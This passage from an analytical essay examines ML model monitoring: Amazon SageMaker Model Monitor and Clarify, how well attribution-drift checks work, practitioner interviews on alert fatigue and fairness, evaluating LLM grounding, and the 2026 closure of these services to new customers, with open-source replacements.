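Clarify may or may not detect the changed income form. Suppose the lender's baseline attributions are the same size as Alice's contributions in the earlier AWS example, which were 32.4 for credit score, 27.2 for employment and 5 for income. If the fault moves income from third place to first, NDCG drops to 0.75 and Clarify raises an alert. In a model where income was already first, the same fault could make income's attribution several times larger without changing the ranking, so Clarify would not raise an alert. Customers can set separate alarms on individual attributions, which would catch both the jump and the collapse, but they have to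 choose the thresholds themselves.

### Attribution drift as an early warning

*Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* presents attribution drift as a possible early sign of lost accuracy, available before labels arrive. In support, it cites an incident at Google that Taly and Sato (2021) described in *Monitoring feature attributions*, a post on Google's cloud blog.

In October 2019, Claudiu Gruia, a Google engineer, received an alert that one feature had become much less important to a model that recommended content to billions of users. Accuracy had also dropped sharply. The feature came from another team, and an infrastructure migration had left it missing for many examples. Gruia retrained the model, which then relied more on two other features, and accuracy recovered.

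The incident shows that attribution monitoring can catch a serious fault, but it is a single success, reported in a post that advertised the same kind of monitoring to Google's customers. A simple check for missing values might also have caught the fault. Unlike Amazon's method, which compares rankings, Google's compares the average size of each attribution, so it would detect a collapse in attributions that left their ranking unchanged.

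Taly and Sato themselves describe a failure that attributions can't reveal. In their example, the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two switches is on. The second switch is always off in the training data, so the model learns to use only the first and is always right. In the live data the second switch is always on, which makes the model always wrong, but its attributions don't change because it doesn't use that switch. A simple test on the inputs would detect the change in the second switch. Attributions also miss concept drift, because SHAP scores depend only on the model and its inputs.

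Attributions have advantages over tests that look at one input at a time. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) generated two features that were independent in the training data and slightly correlated in the new data. In the lender's case, this could mean that high earners now tend to have more debt, although the distributions of income and debt are each unchanged. Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on 50,000 examples found no difference in either feature, but the same tests on the SHAP scores found a clear difference. When the researchers shifted a feature that had no bearing on the outcome, the input test raised a false alarm, while the SHAP scores stayed the same.

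These results come from comparing whole distributions of SHAP scores, which contain much more information than a ranking. Mougan and colleagues also state that their method can't detect concept drift or predict a loss of performance.

The lead researcher, Mougan Navarro, later tested Amazon's NDCG score directly in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025). The tests created shifts of increasing size and measured the correlation between each detector's score and the size of the shift. A correlation of 1 means the score rose exactly in step with the shift. One experiment gradually increased the correlation between two features. Another used US income records and gradually increased the share of people from a group absent from the training data. It was run with both logistic regression and XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees.

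| Detector | Correlated features | New group, logistic regression | New group, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDCG of attribution rankings | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on inputs | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Mougan Navarro's detector | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

NDCG did poorly because a ranking can stay the same while attributions move a long way, then change suddenly when two features trade places. With a new group, the lender would have been better off using the plain input test that Model Monitor already had in 2019. Mougan Navarro had an interest in showing that the new detector was better. He measured how well each score tracked the size of a shift, but not whether the 0.90 alert would have gone off or whether accuracy fell.

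Decker, Thon and colleagues, in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024), name Model Monitor as an example of attribution monitoring and write that it is unclear when the approach reliably signals a drop in performance. They tested a related method on four tabular data sets by deleting a quarter of the values in one column and filling the gaps with the column's average, as might happen with the lender's optional age field. The change in a feature's attribution was almost uncorrelated with the harm to the predictions, with correlations between −0.13 and 0.10.

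Their own method, which estimates the harm more directly, did only somewhat better, staying at or below 0.12 in seven of eight tests. Missing values may be a hard case. The test also compared examples one by one, whereas Model Monitor compares averages, so the result is only indirect evidence against Amazon's check.

Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, compared SHAP rankings before and after a shift, which they mostly created by adding noise to the inputs. On one synthetic data set, a model's ROC AUC (the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one) fell from 94.7% to 84.6%, but its top five features stayed in the same order. They didn't calculate NDCG, but it would have stayed close to 1 because the ranking changed so little.

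In other runs, the feature ranking did change. On a data set about crime in US communities, ROC AUC fell from 90.2% to 81.1%, and only one of the top three features stayed in the top three. On COMPAS, a data set used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, one model's ROC AUC barely moved, from 70.8% to 70.7%, yet two of its top three features swapped places. The rankings alone would not have shown which of these models had deteriorated.

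Zafar and colleagues also used COMPAS to test fairness by adding noise to age and race. The share of people wrongly predicted to reoffend rose from 38% to 70% in the protected group and from 10% to 36% in the privileged group, while accuracy fell by only about four percentage points in each group. Age was not among the top five features by SHAP score before or after the change, so a stable ranking would have been falsely reassuring. A bias check on wrong predictions would have found the problem, but only after the true outcomes were known.

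## 2022 to 2026: interviews, tutorials and the closure of the service to new customers

At first, Model Monitor analysed requests as the endpoint received them, so its drift tests couldn't read the data of many customers, who compressed their requests or sent raw values that the model's own code would transform later. The baseline might hold a yes-or-no column for each job type, while the captured request held the job type as a single word. Amazon responded by adding hooks, short Python programs that customers write to reshape the data before the analysis or the results after it. Almost half of customers came to rely on them, according to *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*.

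Fewer customers wrote the analysis itself, as those with images or text had to do to monitor those inputs. They could supply it in a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run, but only one in three customers took this route. The authors' explanation is that people buy such a service so that they don't have to turn research into working software themselves. (It isn't clear whether they counted all customers or only those whose data didn't fit in tables.)

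About a sixth of the customers Amazon interviewed after the launch preferred to set up monitoring in a graphical interface. Amazon built one that hides most of the options behind defaults. Many customers will probably never change these defaults, which include the five bootstrap rounds that can cause false bias alarms.

### Thirteen interviews

Shergadwala, Lakkaraju and Kenthapadi (2022), in *A Human-Centric Perspective on Model Monitoring*, looked beyond Amazon's customers. They contacted practitioners who either built monitoring tools or needed them for their own applications, and interviewed 13 people individually. The interviewees had worked for an average of 2.7 years in MLOps, the business of running machine learning systems in production. The authors classed four as experts, five as intermediate and four as beginners. They asked everyone four questions, with follow-ups:

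1. What do you use machine learning models for?
2. Why do you need monitoring in these applications?
3. Which aspects of monitoring do you need?
4. What would an ideal monitoring system look like, and what should it tell you?

All 13 interviewees named model performance and data drift. The most basic need was complete and consistent data, and one interviewee said customers wanted to know immediately if a data pipeline broke. Detecting drift, falling performance and unusual inputs came next.

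Five people brought up fairness, bias and model versions. Because these topics were counted together, the number who named fairness alone is unknown. Interviewees saw fairness monitoring as "good to have" and mostly as a response to regulation. One had rarely encountered it outside big banks. On this view, a lender would check for bias drift because its regulator expects it to, and a company in a less regulated business might never check.

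Several complaints were about alerts. One interviewee imagined someone waking him at midnight to look at a drift and said, "if there is no drift, I am going to be mad". Another said an ideal system wouldn't cause alert fatigue, in which people get so many unhelpful alerts that they stop paying attention.

Seasonal patterns can cause such alerts. An interviewee had worked on an app that people used more at weekends, and wondered how a monitor would tell this from a real problem. The lender could have the same difficulty if 25% of its weekday applicants were under 30, but 45% of its weekend applicants were. If it received the same number of applications every day, about 31% of the applicants in the baseline would be under 30. The weekend figure would be 14 percentage points higher, which exceeds AWS's default threshold of 0.1 for the cumulative gap. An hourly check on a busy endpoint would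 therefore report 48 violations every weekend even though nothing was wrong.

The lender could fix this by comparing weekends with earlier weekends. A yearly pattern, such as a rush of applications before Christmas, is harder to account for because learning it takes at least a year of records.

Interviewees also wanted people to decide what to do about a problem. They thought a monitoring system should offer information and suggestions but shouldn't retrain a model by itself. The Model Monitor paper describes a more automatic option, in which a CloudWatch notification starts the retraining. Customers have to set this up, but the two papers, both with Kenthapadi as last author, still differ on automatic retraining.

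The faulty income form shows why a person might want to check the data before retraining a model. An automatic rule could train the new model on a mixture of yearly and monthly incomes, when the lender only needs to repair the form. But fraudsters change their methods quickly, so a card company may lose money every day that a new fraud model waits for approval.

Users also expected to see every metric immediately, although some take much longer to compute than others. Companies that couldn't send customer data to an outside service wanted to run the monitor on their own systems.

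A few interviewees worried that a monitor would need all the software the model needs. Shergadwala and colleagues reply that a monitor can usually work from logs of the model's inputs and outputs. That is true of every check except the attribution check, which has to run the model.

The authors acknowledge that 13 people is a small sample. Even with a random sample, five out of 13 would be compatible with anything from 14% to 68% of practitioners. The sample wasn't random, and people who build or need monitoring tools are likely to think monitoring is important. Some answers were also second-hand, because interviewees were describing what their customers wanted. Two of the three authors worked for Fiddler. The authors defend the sample by saying the interviewees had deep knowledge and extensive experience, which is hard to reconcile with the inclusion of four beginners.

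The study is therefore better evidence of which problems practitioners face than of how common those problems are. A tool vendor has little reason to exaggerate alert fatigue or to report that customers see fairness monitoring as optional, so these findings are more credible than the general enthusiasm for monitoring.

### The tutorials and the case for repeated measurement

The interviews became part of the Model Monitoring in Practice tutorials of 2022 and 2023. Kenthapadi's co-presenters included Lakkaraju, who studies explanations and fairness; Natarajan, who led computer vision work for Alexa; and Sameki, who managed Microsoft's open-source fairness and interpretability toolkits.

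The first part of the tutorial lasted about an hour and a half and covered the reasons for monitoring, the interview findings, the kinds of drift and the available tools. The second part was slightly longer and covered case studies in areas such as hiring, lending, fraud detection and search, followed by open research problems. Only the KDD session lasted three hours, while those at FAccT and The Web Conference lasted 90 minutes.

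The presenters treated monitoring as part of responsible AI and said that it had received less attention than fairness or explainability. Their case amounts to this argument:

1. A company that uses a model to make decisions about people should have good evidence that the model is accurate and fair.
2. A test at launch provides that evidence only for the conditions at the time.
3. Conditions change after launch, and accuracy and fairness can change with them.
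4. Therefore, the company should keep measuring accuracy and fairness for as long as it uses the model.

The third premise is stronger for some models than for others. A model that reads handwritten digits may receive much the same inputs for years, while people actively try to evade a fraud model. So the conclusion doesn't establish how often to measure. It also calls for measuring accuracy and fairness directly, but a lender without labels often has only indirect signs such as data drift.

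One objection is that measurement protects nobody if people ignore the alarms. Suppose the lender runs 50 checks a day, each with a 2% chance of a false alarm. That produces an average of one false alarm a day, or 365 a year. If there are also four real faults a year and the checks catch them all, only about one alarm in 92 is real, which gives engineers a reason to ignore them.

The lender can address the objection by running fewer, better checks and giving a named person the time and authority to respond. Its records are also useful when nobody responds to an alert. If it discovers the faulty form after three months, it can search the captured applications for people it wrongly turned down. But the objection exposes a gap in the argument, because measurement contributes to responsible use only if somebody eventually acts on it.

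People may also be bad at oversight even when they try. Shergadwala and colleagues raise this concern, citing work by Charles Perrow and Ben Green on the limits of human oversight. They also cite studies in which people trusted explanations too much, or became worse at spotting a model's mistakes when the model was supposed to be easy to interpret. For example, a loan officer who sees a chart of feature attributions could feel reassured without good reason.

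Repeated measurement avoids some of these weaknesses. A program can easily calculate an 11-point gap in approval rates that nobody would notice by reading applications one at a time. The lender can also decide in advance how to respond, for example by having a loan officer review every rejection until an engineer finds the fault. But someone still has to choose the metrics and diagnose the cause, and may do either badly.

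Three of the four presenters also had a commercial interest, because they worked for companies that sold monitoring tools, and the tutorial's list of tools included products from all three companies. This matters little for the argument, since a lender could do the measuring with its own code, but more for the company case studies, which may favour successes. Naveed and colleagues found that 45 of the 78 sources presenting a monitoring approach or tool offered no formal evaluation. Forty-two of those 45 came from outside the academic literature, mainly from monitoring tools' websites.

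### Monitoring language models

After the tutorials, Kenthapadi turned to large language models, which write text instead of predicting a single outcome. At Fiddler, he led work on feedback and observability for language models in production, according to the speaker page *Krishnaram Kenthapadi*.

In *Grounding and Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Kenthapadi, Sameki and Taly (2024) apply the idea of looking for shifts in live data to large language models. A company could measure changes in the distribution of its users' prompts or the model's responses, which, combined with user feedback, might reveal subjects on which the model does badly. They say only that this "could be helpful" and report no test of it.

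A written answer often has no single ground truth label. The authors discuss grounding as a partial substitute, which requires every claim in an answer to be traceable to a document the company has chosen. A hospital's chatbot, for example, might have to base its answers on a patient's records. A program can check grounding without waiting for an outcome.

Small models were cheap enough to run on every answer, but they did poorly on claims such as "the patient's latest blood pressure is 130/80", which can't be checked without comparing dates. Large language models reasoned better but were expensive to use this way.

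Existing metrics don't cover every failure. After a *New York Times* journalist reported unexpected behaviour by Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Microsoft added a category to its evaluations for "Disparaging, Existential, and Argumentative" harms. Kenthapadi and colleagues use this case to argue that companies need ways to react quickly to harms they didn't anticipate, as well as thorough testing before launch. The case also shows a limit of the tutorials' argument, since repeated measurement can reveal changes in what a company already measures, but here an outsider noticed the missing category.

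### The closure of Model Monitor and Clarify

When AWS closed Model Monitor to new customers on 30 July 2026, it also closed Clarify to them, according to its *Clarify availability change*. AWS continues to work on the security and availability of both services for existing customers. Its only explanation, given in the Model Monitor notice, is that it made the decision "after careful consideration". It doesn't mention low demand or poor results, so the closure is not evidence that the checks failed. AWS advises customers to continue monitoring with other tools.

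The replacements are mostly open-source programs that run in the customer's own AWS account. Several use Evidently, an open-source monitoring library, and together they cover the same kinds of drift as the old services:

| What to monitor | Replacement | When it raises an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Data drift | Evidently compares each feature with the baseline | By default, when over 30% of features have drifted (batch version) |
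| Model quality | Evidently computes accuracy and related scores once labels arrive | By default, when accuracy is below 0.80, F1 below 0.70 or ROC AUC below 0.75 (endpoint version) |
| Bias drift | Evidently computes the same scores for each group | When a gap exceeds the customer's own limit |
| Attribution drift | The SHAP library computes feature importance on a schedule | AWS gives no default |
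| Language model outputs | Language models score safety, relevance, fluency and other qualities | AWS gives no default |

For data drift, Evidently computes the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic and the population stability index (PSI). With $p_i$ as the share of live data in bin $i$ and $q_i$ as the share of the baseline, the index is

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

In the earlier example with four income bins, the PSI is about 0.17. Splitting every bin into equal halves does not change it, which is an advantage over the measure in the Model Monitor paper, the largest gap between bars.

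The default alerts can miss a fault like this. The faulty form changes only income, one of the five features (20%) in the lender's model, so the batch version would record the drift but not raise an alert. AWS also offers a lighter version for endpoints, which raises an alert when more than 5% of features drift. That would catch the fault in this model, but not in one with 25 features, where income is only 4% of the total. The lender could avoid this by listing income as a critical feature, because the lighter version raises an alert whenever a critical feature drifts.

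The defaults for model quality have a similar weakness. A model whose accuracy fell from 95% to 82% would still be above the 80% limit. Model Monitor took its thresholds from a baseline job, so they reflected that model's earlier performance. Customers can change the new limits but have to recognize the need themselves.

Bias and attributions require still more work. AWS notes that Clarify's bias metrics are standard formulas and advises customers to reproduce them in their own code. For attributions, it recommends the SHAP library, which Clarify uses, but doesn't specify a replacement for the NDCG score.

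AWS presents the extra control as an advantage, and it does let customers avoid weaknesses such as NDCG's insensitivity to a collapse in the attributions. But many customers had chosen Model Monitor so that they wouldn't have to build their own monitoring tools. They now get sample code that they have to adapt, test and maintain.

### Monitoring practice in 2026

The 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues covers 94 sources, 37 of them academic, and suggests that the interviewees' complaints are still current. Poorly chosen thresholds and excessive alerts appear as a problem in 15 sources, and nine describe difficulty in telling real drift from seasonal variation or noise. Fairness still gets less attention than data drift. Only two sources monitor concept drift. (These are counts of publications and tool websites, so they don't show what share of companies do any of this.)

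Software now handles most detection and alerting, while people still do much of the setup of monitors and investigation of faults. The 2022 interviewees wanted people to keep control of the response, but that is probably not the only reason people still do this work. The most frequently reported difficulty was finding the root cause, which 31 sources mentioned. A fault may start in the data, the model, the surrounding software or the application that uses the predictions, and none of the sources monitored the whole system. Another 30 sources mentioned unclear responsibilities or missing skills, which better detectors won't fix.

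Evidence is thinnest for generative AI. Of the 50 sources that cover it, 46 come from outside the academic literature and 33 are tool websites. Many of these tools use one language model to judge another's answers, as AWS's replacements do, but few studies test how often its judgments match those of users or experts. Naveed and colleagues recommend comparing the judge's scores with human assessments across models and over time. They also recommend reviewing some of the cases that a monitor did not flag, because reviewing only the alarms does not show what the monitor missed.
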